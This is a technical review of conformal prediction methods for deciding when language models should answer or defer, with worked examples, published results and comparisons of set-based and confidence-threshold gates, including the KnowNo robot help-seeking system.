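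To choose the thresholds, the method runs the complete procedure on the calibration questions for many combinations of values. For each combination, it counts the questions whose final set has no acceptable answer and calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were above ε. With 100 questions and ε = 0.2, a true rate of 20% would produce 12 or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, so seeing that few is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Testing many combinations raises the risk that one passes by luck, so the method uses part of the data to rank the combinations by how promising they look and the rest to test them in that order, stopping at the first that fails. From those that pass, it picks one that gives short sets and wastes few samples. Stopping sampling early does not weaken the guarantee, because the calibration questions go through the same stopping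 rule as new ones.

The method also gives a stronger kind of guarantee than the basic algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data (95% in the paper), at least a fraction 1 − ε of new questions get a set containing an acceptable answer. If no combination passes, the method returns nothing.

Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using models that are small by current standards. Over 100 random trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, the stopping rules that used the model's likelihoods gave sets less than half the size of those from drawing a fixed number of samples, averaged over the range of targets.

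An answer counts as "acceptable" if it passes an automatic check, so the guarantee is only as meaningful as that check. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly, but a news summary only had to reach a word-overlap score of 0.35 with a human-written summary.

### When the correct answer is never sampled

The threshold can only select from answers the model has sampled, so the set's coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. Much of the work since 2025 starts from this limit, because some earlier methods assumed that the samples would always include a correct answer.

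Li and colleagues show how a developer can compute the lowest achievable miss rate before promising a target. The developer draws a fixed number of samples for each of n calibration questions, counts the questions for which no sample is acceptable, and divides that count by n + 1. With 12 failures in 100 questions, the result is 12/101, or 11.9%, so a 90% coverage target is out of reach. Their rule for setting the threshold also counts the new question as a possible failure, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 13/101, or 12.9%. With thousands of calibration questions, the difference is negligible.

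They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, drawing 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short when the target was below the limit, but stayed close to the target or exceeded it when the target was above the limit. Drawing more samples lowered the limit, but each addition helped less than the one before.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) derives the same limit and keeps the calibration questions whose samples were all wrong. Dropping them would make any target look attainable, but the guarantee would then apply only to questions with at least one correct sample, and nobody can tell whether a new question is one of them.

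Prediction sets built from sampled answers can fall far short of their target coverage. Azizi drew 50 samples per question, grouped them by meaning, and built sets with a 90% coverage target for three models and six datasets. Only 2 of the 18 combinations reached the target. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, coverage was 36.7%. The sets kept every correct answer the model produced, so the whole shortfall came from questions where none of the 50 samples was correct. These sets still contained only 1.77 answers on average. A short set can therefore mean that the model keeps giving the same few wrong answers, and a system that answers whenever the set is short would let many of them through.

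#### Refusing a target

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) checks whether a target miss rate α is feasible before building any sets. For each possible number of samples, it counts the calibration questions that have no acceptable answer among the samples and computes an upper bound on the true miss rate that holds with 95% confidence. For example, three misses in 100 questions give a bound of about 7.6%. It then uses the smallest number of samples whose bound is at most α. If even the maximum number is not enough, it rejects the target.

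It then removes unlikely answers from the samples. Using only the calibration questions that do have an acceptable answer, it sets a threshold that wrongly removes all the acceptable answers in at most a share β of cases. A set can fail because sampling missed the answer or because the filter removed it, so the total risk is at most

α + (1 − α)β = α + β − αβ.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the bound is 14.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the measured miss rate was 13.2%, and the filter cut the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. Miss rates stayed below the bound across five models. An earlier method, which assumed the correct answer would always appear among the samples, missed more than 6% of the time in one test with a target of 3%. The new method does not make up for a weak model, though. On CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, the reported filtering results allow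 a sampling risk of 25%. *MiRD* (2026) divides the risk in the same way, bounding the sampling failures first and then calibrating the filter.

#### Abstaining question by question

Refusing a target affects every question, including the easy ones. Shahrokhi and colleagues instead decide whether to abstain on each question separately, before drawing any samples. A small predictor estimates the chance that one sample will be correct. The formula for the number of samples converts this chance into a number, which a conformal correction then adjusts. At α = 0.1, a predicted chance of 0.3 gives 7 samples before the correction, and a chance of 0.05 gives 45. If the corrected number exceeds the maximum of 25, the system abstains.

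They tested this with GPT-4o-mini on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model produced a correct answer within 25 samples about 85% of the time. The method of Quach and colleagues abstained on every question until the tolerated miss rate reached 20%. The new method, with a predictor that used the hidden state of a smaller open model, answered some questions at a tolerated miss rate of about 10%.

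Noorani and colleagues let a set include an extra label, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not produced. They judge when a set needs this label by estimating the probability of the unseen answers from the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. In the earlier example of ten samples, only molybdenum appeared once, so the estimate is 1/10. They use a related estimate to decide whether another sample is worth drawing, so the system draws more samples for questions where new answers are still likely to appear. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 95% target, 16% of the sets needed the extra label. With the label added to the method of Quach and colleagues, and the same average number of samples, 70% did. That comparison used only 300 problems, and it used the older method in a way it was not designed for.

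Both methods meet their coverage targets by counting an abstention or an "everything else" label as a success. Suppose a system abstains on 40 of 100 questions and gives a set containing the correct answer on another 50. Its coverage is 90% by this count, but only 50 of the 60 sets that a user could act on, or 83%, contain the correct answer. Comparing such methods therefore also requires the abstention rate and the coverage on the remaining questions.

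The estimate of unseen answers measures whether the model has more answers to give, not whether the correct one is missing. Like semantic entropy, it is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In Azizi's tests on 29 combinations of model and dataset, the estimate predicted a missing correct answer with an AUC of only 0.55, and a gate based on it abstained on 88% of questions. A detector that Azizi trained to predict missing correct answers reached an AUC of 0.78 and abstained on 46% of questions, but the correct answer was actually missing in only 57% of those abstentions.

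A larger model raises the limit somewhat. The samples included a correct answer for 61% of questions with Qwen3-8B and 66% with Qwen3-32B, though the larger model reached only 37% on SimpleQA. Frontier models probably do better, but a developer has to measure the limit for their own model and questions before choosing a target.

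## When do a prediction set and a confidence threshold make the same decision?

A prediction set and a confidence score often come from the same probabilities, so a gate on one can make the same decisions as a gate on the other. Let p₁ be the highest probability that the model gives to any answer, and p₂ the second highest. Under the fixed rule, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least τ. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, list the three possible results:

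- If p₁ < τ, the set is empty.
- If p₁ ≥ τ and p₂ < τ, the set is a singleton, and the gate lets the model answer.
- If p₂ ≥ τ, the set has at least two answers.

A confidence threshold uses only p₁. The two gates can therefore disagree only when p₂ affects the result.

### When the runner-up makes no difference

When τ is above 1/2, the singleton gate is the same as the threshold p₁ ≥ τ. The probabilities add up to 1, so if the top answer has at least τ, the others share at most 1 − τ, which is less than τ, and the condition on p₂ holds automatically. The set therefore can't contain two answers, and the model abstains only when the set is empty.

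Calibration gives a τ above 0.5 only if the model is already accurate. With a 90% coverage target, the correct answer must receive more than half of the probability on about 90% of the calibration questions. Wang, Xie and colleagues had three models state probabilities for ten options and discuss the question over several rounds, then averaged the models' final probabilities. At a 90% target, τ was 0.87 for mathematics questions but only 0.02 for engineering questions.

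With two possible answers, the gates coincide at any τ. Since p₂ = 1 − p₁, a τ of at most 1/2 gives a singleton exactly when p₁ > 1 − τ. Values of 0.3 and 0.7 for τ therefore both put the cutoff for p₁ at 0.7. The only difference is that when the gate abstains, the set contains both answers at 0.3 and neither at 0.7. A question with p₁ = 0.6 gets both answers at one τ and none at the other, so the difference comes from the coverage target and not from the question. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, interpret two-answer sets as a sign of ambiguity and empty sets as a sign that the input is unusual, but that interpretation doesn't work for this simple score.

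The adaptive rule also reduces to a confidence threshold, however many answers there are. The second answer enters the set only if p₁ is at most the calibrated level q̂, so the set is a singleton exactly when p₁ > q̂.

### When the gates disagree

The remaining case is the fixed rule with τ at or below 1/2 and K ≥ 3 possible answers. If p₁ is above 1 − τ, p₂ must be below τ, so the set is always a singleton. In any singleton, p₁ is at least τ and each of the other K − 1 answers has a probability below τ, so p₁ must also be above 1 − (K − 1)τ. If p₁ meets both of these requirements but is not above 1 − τ, the set is a singleton exactly when p₂ is below τ.

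For four answers and τ = 0.2, the disputed range of p₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.8. For ten answers and τ = 0.02, as in the engineering questions, it runs from 0.82 to 0.98. The range is widest when τ = 1/K and shrinks to nothing as τ approaches 0 or 1/2. Two questions from the first case show what can happen inside it:

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Set at τ = 0.2 | Singleton gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10 | {A, B} | Defer |
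| 0.45, 0.19, 0.18, 0.18 | {A} | Answer |

The gate defers the question with the higher top probability and answers the one with the lower. No threshold on p₁ can do this, because any threshold that accepts 0.45 also accepts 0.55. The reversal happens because the fixed rule is designed to keep sets short. It adds B only if that raises the chance of covering the correct answer by enough to justify a longer set, regardless of how likely the top answer is to be correct. At this τ, the 25-point gain for the first set is large enough, while the 19-point gain for the second is too small.

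#### Is the reversal ever desirable?

The reversal is a mistake if the probabilities are accurate, all errors carry the same penalty, and all deferrals carry the same penalty. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering the first question earns 0.1 × (1 + c) more points on average than answering the second. At c = 1, the singleton gate abstains on the first question, where answering would gain 0.1 points on average, and answers the second, where answering loses 0.1 points on average.

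Deferring the first question and answering the second can make sense if some deferrals take more of a reviewer's time than others. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1.5 points, and deferring loses 0.1 points when two candidates stand out but 0.5 points when the alternatives are all about equally likely. Answering the first question scores −0.125 on average, so deferring it at −0.1 is slightly better. Answering the second scores −0.375 on average, which is better than deferring it at −0.5. The singleton gate would make the right choice both times, but only by luck, because it doesn't use these penalties. A developer who knows them can compare the scores for answering and deferring directly.

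Inaccurate probabilities are another possible reason. A model may spread some probability over many poor answers, which lowers p₁ even though the top answer has no serious rival. In that case the runner-up's probability, p₂, could be the better guide. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi et al., 2026) tested both on four image-classification datasets with at least 100 classes each. The least certain predictions were discarded first, and the accuracy of the rest was averaged over discard rates from 0 to 90%. Ranking by p₁ was better on three datasets, by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and ranking by p₂ was better on the fourth by about 1 point. These results from image classifiers give no reason to prefer p₂ by default.

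### How often can singletons be wrong?

Set coverage does put a limit on the error rate of a singleton gate, though often a weak one. A set can miss the correct answer in three ways, and together they account for the whole miss rate:

P(empty) + P(singleton and wrong) + P(larger set without the correct answer) ≤ α.

The middle term alone is therefore at most α. Dividing it by the share of questions that get singletons gives

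P(wrong, given a singleton) ≤ α / P(singleton).

With α = 0.1, the error rate among singletons is at most 12.5% if 80% of questions get singletons, and at most 25% if 40% do. If 10% or fewer do, the bound is 100% or more and therefore uninformative. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every miss falls on a singleton, as in the earlier example with 10 wrong answers among 40 singletons.

The error rate among singletons is at most α divided by the singleton rate. A stricter coverage target lowers α but also makes singletons rarer, so it can raise this bound. If lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts the singleton rate from 40% to 15%, the bound rises from 25% to 33%.

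The study by Wang, Xie and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. These are their results before the models had discussed the questions, at a 95% coverage target:

| Subject | Singleton rate | Bound on errors among singletons | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.9% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Engineering | 26.8% | 18.7% | 3.1% |
| Law | 1.5% | 333% | 0% |

The law figure is based on about eight questions. In engineering, most of the misses must have come from larger sets, which the gate would have deferred anyway.

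Empty sets tighten the bound because they use up part of the allowed miss rate without causing a wrong answer. Subtracting their probability from α gives (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton). Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove that with two classes this is the exact error rate on singletons, because a set with both classes always includes the correct one. The proof applies to a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and receives each correct answer before the next question. With a fixed calibration set, the true miss rate may be somewhat above α, so the formula needs a correction, which they say earlier papers left out.

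The formula can also estimate the error rate among singletons without new labels. Suppose 1,000 new questions with two possible answers produce 400 singletons and 20 empty sets at α = 0.1. About 100 sets should miss the correct answer, including the 20 empty ones, so about 80 of the 400 singletons, or 20%, should be wrong. With more than two possible answers, some misses may come from larger sets, so 20% would be an estimate of the upper limit.

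A developer can also control the error rate of the selected sets directly. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) chooses a threshold that keeps a ratio at or below α. The numerator is the rate of selected but wrong sets on the calibration questions, with one extra error added for safety, and the denominator is the share of new questions whose sets are selected. Keeping the ratio within this limit bounds the expected share of errors among the selected sets. If a system selects only singletons and answers only those questions, this is a bound on the expected share of its answers that are wrong.

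### What set size leaves out

A gate that uses only the size of a set discards most of the information in the probabilities. In the earlier worked example, the planet and treaty questions both got singletons, although their top probabilities were 0.91 and 0.31. Chau and colleagues point out that with K possible answers, set size has at most K + 1 values. Size can't rank one singleton above another, so a developer who wants the model to answer slightly fewer questions has to change the coverage target and recompute the sets.

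#### Sets designed to be singletons

The fixed rule is designed to keep the average set small, which doesn't always produce the most singletons. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026) give each set a penalty of λ per answer, plus 1 if it has more than one answer, and look for the lowest average penalty at a given coverage. A second answer adds 1 + λ to the penalty, but each further answer adds only λ. The method therefore favors singletons, even if some other sets get longer.

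In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, at 95% coverage, the fixed rule returned more than one answer on 67.5% of questions, compared with 58.7% for the proposed method. The proposed method's sets were slightly larger on average, with 2.48 answers rather than 2.43.

When λ is very large, the method becomes the fixed rule. When λ is zero, the method penalizes only sets that are not singletons, so the set contains the top answer alone if p₁ reaches a calibrated threshold and every possible answer otherwise. Designing sets purely to produce singletons is therefore equivalent to using a confidence threshold. On MMLU, this version had the smallest share of sets with more than one answer, 54.4%.

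Its guarantee is also easier to interpret for a gate. A set of every possible answer always includes the correct one, so only singletons can miss, and the 5% miss rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Since 45.6% of questions got singletons, about 11% of the singletons were wrong.

#### Measures that use every coverage level

Chau and colleagues try to recover a finer ranking by looking at the sets for all values of α together. They start from the *conformal p-value* of each answer. With the fixed rule, this is

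(1 + number of calibration questions whose correct answer had a probability no higher than this answer's) / (n + 1).

An answer belongs to the prediction set exactly when its p-value is above α, so the p-values determine the set at every coverage level. They also define a *credal set*, the family of all probability distributions that give each prediction set at least its target coverage. The more these distributions differ, the more uncertain the prediction.

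One way to measure this is *generalised Hartley nonspecificity*. It is the average of log₂(set size) over all values of α from 0 to 1, counting an empty set as zero. The table shows its value for each of the three questions from the worked example, using the same 19 calibration questions.

| Question | p-values, highest first | Set size at α = 0.1 | Hartley measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.70, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
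| Treaty | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Metal | 0.35, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 |

For the planet question, the set contains all four answers when α is below 0.05 and at most one answer otherwise, so the measure is 0.05 × log₂ 4 = 0.10. Unlike set size, the measure separates the planet question from the treaty question. But it rates the treaty answer as more certain than the metal answer, even though the treaty answer has a probability of 0.31 and the metal answer has a probability of 0.62. The measure depends on how plausible the competing answers are and does not reflect a low p-value for the top answer. Chau and colleagues suggest reporting that p-value separately.

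In the paper's image tests with the fixed rule, the Hartley measure beat set size on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points of average accuracy. It was clearly better than p₁ on two datasets and about equal on the other two. But with three other rules for building sets, p₁ beat all five credal measures on every combination of dataset and model. The credal measures recover much of the information that set size discards, but a system that already has the probabilities can often do as well with p₁.

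### Guarantees for a confidence threshold

A threshold on a single score can have a finite-sample guarantee, although such guarantees are sometimes given as a reason to use prediction sets. *Conformal risk control* extends the calibration argument from missed answers to other kinds of loss, provided that moving the threshold in one direction never increases the loss. When the threshold decides whether a model answers, the loss can be 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or abstains. Raising the threshold never increases this loss because it can only turn answers into abstentions.

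Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, apply this to questions that need several steps of reasoning. The model writes 16 solutions to each question, and each solution votes for its final answer, with a weight based on a quality score. The winning answer's share of the vote is the confidence score. From n calibration questions, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

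(number answered and wrong + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the new question as if the model had answered it wrongly. With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers, since (19 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.1. If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, the probability that the model answers the new question and is wrong is at most 10%, averaged over calibration sets. This holds for any score, even a poor one.

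#### Two error rates

The guarantee covers the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. A user who has received an answer needs a different number, the share of answers given that are wrong. The two are related by

answered and wrong = answer rate × error rate among answered questions.

If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 8 of them wrong, it meets a 10% limit on the first rate, even though 40% of its answers are wrong. A system that always abstains meets any such limit, as Gu and colleagues note. In their results, similar values of the first rate go with quite different values of the second:

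| Model and test | Limit on answered and wrong | Answer rate | Answered and wrong | Errors among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, hardest MATH problems | 10% | 55% | 9.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, hardest MATH problems | 5% | 45% | 4.6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, grade-school problems | 10% | 95% | 9.4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, grade-school problems | 5% | 80% | 4.2% | 5% |

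Without a gate, the weighted vote was right on 53% of the hardest MATH problems. A gate that answered a random fifth of these problems would also have met the 10% limit, but 47% of its answers would have been wrong. The real gate answered far more problems at the same limit because its confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones. The guarantee doesn't measure that separation, so a developer also has to check the answer rate.

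A limit on the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly suits an organisation that wants to cap total mistakes per thousand questions received. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among answered questions is more useful, because everyone can see whether the model answered. Limiting that rate is also stricter, since keeping it below α keeps the share of all questions answered wrongly below α as well.

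#### Bounding errors among the answers given

Conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to the error rate among answered questions, because raising the threshold can increase that rate, for example by removing only correct answers. Statistical testing avoids this problem. For each threshold, the developer counts the calibration answers that pass and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. If 4 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the bound at 95% confidence is 8.9%, so that threshold meets a 10% limit.

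*Learn Then Test* is a general framework for choosing among many thresholds in this way. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it corrects for the number of hypotheses tested. The simplest correction divides the allowed failure probability δ by the number of thresholds. Another, which Quach and colleagues use, tests the hypotheses in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can't reject.

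This kind of guarantee needs a fair amount of data. Certifying a 10% error rate at 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted answers for a single threshold, even if all of them are correct. With 20 candidate thresholds and the simple correction, the minimum rises to 57. For a 1% error rate, the minimum is 299 even with a single threshold.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested the approach on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of a set of commonsense questions wrong when it answered every question. With a 5% error limit it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong, and with a 10% limit it answered 87% and got 9.2% of those wrong. For Vicuna-7B, which was wrong 41% of the time, no threshold passed for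 the 5% limit in any of 100 random splits of the data. In that case the method reports that the limit is out of reach, even though a system that always abstains would still satisfy the guarantee.

Dong and Shinnou's experiments don't quite match their proof, though. The proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, whereas the experiments use the full δ for every threshold and keep the loosest one that passes. They justify this as testing in a fixed order, but their algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure. If it did, it would always stop at the first threshold, which accepts only one answer, too few to pass. The measured error rates were mostly below the limits anyway. An exception was Vicuna-13B at the 5% limit, which got a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits and averaged 5.5% errors in those.

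With the full correction and little data, few models get a threshold. Shen used 200 calibration questions for each of 22 combinations of model and test, with verbalized confidence as the score. Only three combinations got a threshold for a 20% error limit, and none did for a 10% limit. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B on school science questions, answered 99.8% of the test questions with 8.1% errors, so its true error rate was probably below 10%. But 200 calibration questions were too few to prove this, because even 16 errors in 200 answers would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 12%, before any correction for multiple thresholds.

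Xu and colleagues instead choose the answer rate first and then bound the accuracy. They set the threshold so that the model answers a chosen share of questions, use conformal calibration to find a lower limit on the share of correct answers that pass, and combine the two with Bayes' rule:

accuracy among answered ≥ (share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy) / answer rate.

If a model would get 60% of all questions right, but answers only half of all questions and keeps at least 75% of its correct answers, then at least 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 90% of the answers it gives are correct. The full formula also adjusts slightly for the size of the calibration set. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers that passed the gate were correct, the best result among the methods compared.

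The bound is not a strict finite-sample guarantee, because it treats the accuracy measured on the calibration questions as the true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, a model that gets 60 right could easily have a true accuracy of 55%, and the 90% in the example would then be 82.5%. A developer could fix this by replacing the measured accuracy with a lower confidence bound, but the guarantee would be weaker.

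## Which signal catches more errors in direct comparisons?

Either kind of gate can have a guarantee, so a developer choosing between them will also want to know which catches more errors in practice. Any gate catches more errors if it defers more questions, so a fair test has to apply both gates to the same model outputs and have them defer the same share of questions. The most direct test on language models, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, uses the same outputs for both gates but doesn't match the share of questions they defer.

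### Four gates on the same probabilities

Conformal Social Choice, described earlier, averages the probabilities of three debating models, here Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The main test used eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options per question. After a first round, the models read summaries of one another's answers and revised their probabilities three times. Half of the questions in each subject were used for calibration, leaving 4,158 for testing.

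Debate raised accuracy, but it also led the models to agree on wrong answers. Of the 1,963 questions they first disagreed on, all three ended up with the same wrong answer on 469 (24%). In total, after debate, all three agreed on the right answer to 3,434 questions and on a wrong answer to 586, so a system that acts whenever the models agree would act on all 586 errors.

The researchers compared four gates on these questions after the last round:

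- The *set gate* answers when the prediction set, built for 95% coverage, is a singleton.
- The *fixed threshold* answers when the top probability is at least 0.95.
- The *tuned top-probability threshold* has a separate value for each subject. It is the value that answers the most calibration questions while keeping at least 95% of those answers correct.
- The *tuned entropy threshold* works the same way but uses the entropy of all the probabilities, which is low when one option has nearly all of the probability.

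The last two columns of the table follow from the first two and the number of questions.

| Gate | Wrong answers deferred | Right answers deferred | All answers deferred | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set gate | 81.9% | 31.9% | 39.2% | 4.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 79.4% | 26.8% | 34.5% | 4.6% |
| Tuned top probability | 79.7% | 33.5% | 40.2% | 5.0% |
| Tuned entropy | 80.0% | 35.1% | 41.7% | 5.0% |

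The set gate deferred the most errors. It deferred 15 more than the fixed threshold did, but also 176 more right answers. Under the scoring rule from the first section, which deducts c points for each error, the set gate scores higher than the threshold only when 15c is more than 176, so c has to be about 12 or higher.

Even then, the set gate might not be the better choice, because a developer who wanted to catch more errors could instead raise the fixed threshold above 0.95. The set gate caught 15 more errors by deferring another 191 answers, while deferring that many at random would have caught about 9. The published figures don't show whether a higher threshold would have caught more or fewer than 15.

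The set gate did better than both tuned thresholds on both counts, but that isn't clear evidence for sets either. The set gate's target was 95% set coverage and the tuned thresholds' target was 95% accuracy among the answers given, which can require very different amounts of deferral. The differences are also small, at 11 to 15 errors out of 586, and all the thresholds come from one random split of the questions, so another split might change the ranking.

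Wang, Xie and colleagues themselves conclude that the scalar gates are competitive. They see the advantages of sets as the coverage guarantee and the list of candidates a reviewer receives, which the next section covers. The thresholds they tuned for the scalar gates have no guarantee, although the methods in the previous section could supply one.

### How the results vary by subject

The results differ widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. Each cell below gives the number of wrong answers deferred, then the number of right answers deferred, both calculated from the published percentages.

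| Subject | Set gate | Fixed threshold | Tuned top probability | Tuned entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (67 wrong, 335 right) | 59 and 232 | 55 and 179 | 64 and 290 | 67 and 325 |
| Chemistry (63 wrong, 494 right) | 52 and 93 | 49 and 52 | 42 and 29 | 39 and 26 |
| Math (35 wrong, 631 right) | 4 and 4 | 21 and 40 | 7 and 2 | 6 and 1 |

In Chemistry, the tuned top-probability threshold missed a third of the errors, but only 4.3% of the answers it let through were wrong, so it met its target. The set gate lowered that rate to 2.7%. It caught 10 more errors but also deferred 64 more right answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues call the tuned thresholds' result a poor trade-off when the goal is safety. Under the scoring rule above, that is true if the penalty for an error is more than 6.4 points.

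In Health, the tuned thresholds deferred more than the set gate. The models were less accurate in this subject, so thresholds tuned for 95% accuracy let through few answers. The entropy threshold let through only 10, all of them right. The set gate let through 111 answers, of which 7.2% were wrong. The fixed threshold was more useful than the set gate here because it let through 168 answers with almost the same error rate, 7.1%.

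The set gate caught only 4 of the 35 errors in Math, because the models were already right on 94% of the questions. Sets with only the top answer came close to 95% coverage, so calibration gave an inclusion threshold of 0.26, and any question with a top probability above 0.74 got a set with one answer. The fixed threshold caught 21 errors and deferred only 36 more right answers than the set gate. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about 2 points.

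Before the debate, the upper bound on the error rate among single-answer sets was 6.7% in Math and 333% in Law, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. After the last round, the set gate let through 658 unanimous answers in Math, and 4.7% were wrong. In Law it let through 18, and 4 of them (22%) were wrong, even though the sets contained the correct answer on 96.4% of all Law questions. The other three gates all had error rates of at least 18% in Law.

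#### Pairs with similar answer rates

In five subjects, one of the two thresholds on the top probability happened to let through nearly as many answers as the set gate. The two signals can therefore be compared at nearly equal numbers of answers in these subjects, which the overall figures don't allow. These counts also come from the published percentages.

| Subject | Threshold | Answers given: set gate | Answers given: threshold | Errors: set gate | Errors: threshold |
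|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Tuned | 658 | 657 | 31 | 28 |
| Physics | Fixed | 539 | 531 | 17 | 18 |
| Economics | Fixed | 285 | 293 | 19 | 24 |
| Engineering | Tuned | 231 | 220 | 10 | 9 |
| Psychology | Fixed | 189 | 184 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 1,902 | 1,885 | 83 | 85 |

The set gate's error rate over the five subjects was 4.4%, and the thresholds' was 4.5%. The comparison is rough because it mixes two kinds of threshold and leaves out the three subjects where the answer rates differed more. Still, it suggests that most of the differences in the first table come from how much each gate defers and in which subjects.

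Outside Math, the inclusion thresholds after the last round were between 0.003 and 0.027, so the top option in any singleton had more than three quarters of the probability. A high threshold on the top probability therefore selects much the same questions, which would explain the similarity.

### Other tests, other models and a stricter target

Wang, Xie and colleagues also ran the set gate on two tests with four options per question, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and an extended version of GPQA (graduate-level science). It deferred 90.8% of the unanimous wrong answers on LogiQA and 87.3% on GPQA, compared with 81.9% on MMLU-Pro. But it also deferred 74.2% of the unanimous right answers on LogiQA and 61.6% on GPQA. About 10% of the answers it let through were wrong on each test, more than twice the rate on MMLU-Pro. A gate can therefore catch a larger share of errors on one test than on another,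 even though more of the answers it lets through are wrong. The paper gives no scalar results for LogiQA or GPQA.

A second group of models, with Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen-3 32B, gave somewhat weaker results on five of the subjects. The set gate deferred 77.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 27.2% of the right ones, compared with 81.8% and 26.1% for the first group on the same subjects.

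Coverage in Physics also fell short with the second group of models, ranging from 90.5% to 92.6% over the five rounds against a target of 95%. When the researchers repeated the random split 20 times with the first group, coverage in Physics had a standard deviation of only 1.0 to 1.3 points, so a gap of up to 4.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. They describe it as variability between groups of models and between subjects. But the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on which models produce the probabilities, so a shortfall this large could also mean there is a fault in the procedure.

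With a 99% coverage target, the sets became almost useless, averaging 9.2 options in Law, 8.0 in Engineering and 4.0 in Math after the last round of debate. Debate enlarged the sets in several subjects because it made the models more confident in their remaining errors as well as in their right answers. When a model is confidently wrong, it gives the correct option a probability close to zero. A 99% target requires the sets to cover nearly all of these cases, so calibration lowers the inclusion threshold to nearly zero and most options enter every set. In Chemistry, debate raised accuracy from 83% to 87%, but the average set grew from 7.1 options to 8.3.

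### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the singleton gate in robotics. Their paper, *Robots That Ask For Help*, presents KnowNo, a system that lets a robot ask a person when an instruction is unclear. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which one.

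KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. A language model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The system then gives the model all five options and uses the probabilities of the five letters as scores. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. Conformal prediction with the fixed rule builds a set of options from the scores. The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option, and otherwise asks a person to choose from the set.

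#### Calibration over several steps

A task with several steps needs a stronger guarantee, because one wrong step can ruin it. If each step's set independently had a 90% chance of containing the right action, the chance that all five sets in a five-step task did would be only 59%. The steps also aren't exchangeable, since each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They score each calibration task by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step. If the correct steps in a task got 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, its score is 0.6. They then find one threshold that the chosen share of tasks score above, and apply it at every step. If a new task's score is above the threshold, the probability of every correct step is too, so every set contains the correct step. The robot can build each set without knowing the later steps.

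With 400 calibration tasks, the method keeps the success rate at or above the target with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration data. This assumes that the person always answers correctly, the model has an accurate description of the scene, and the robot can carry out each action.

#### What the baselines test

A robot that always asks for help would also succeed, so the important measure is how often it asks at a given success rate. The main baseline, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities but no conformal calibration. It adds options in order until their total probability passes a chosen level. For the real-robot tests, the researchers adjusted this level in simulation until both methods had the same rate of correct plans. One robot sorted toy food in several steps, and the other did single-step tasks in an office kitchen. The main language model was Google's PaLM-2L.

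| Task and method | Correct plans | Average set size | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 2.04 | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | – | 0% |

The share of steps at which KnowNo asked for help was 14 percentage points lower in both settings. In the sorting test, though, the robot still asked at least once in 92% of the 50 trials.

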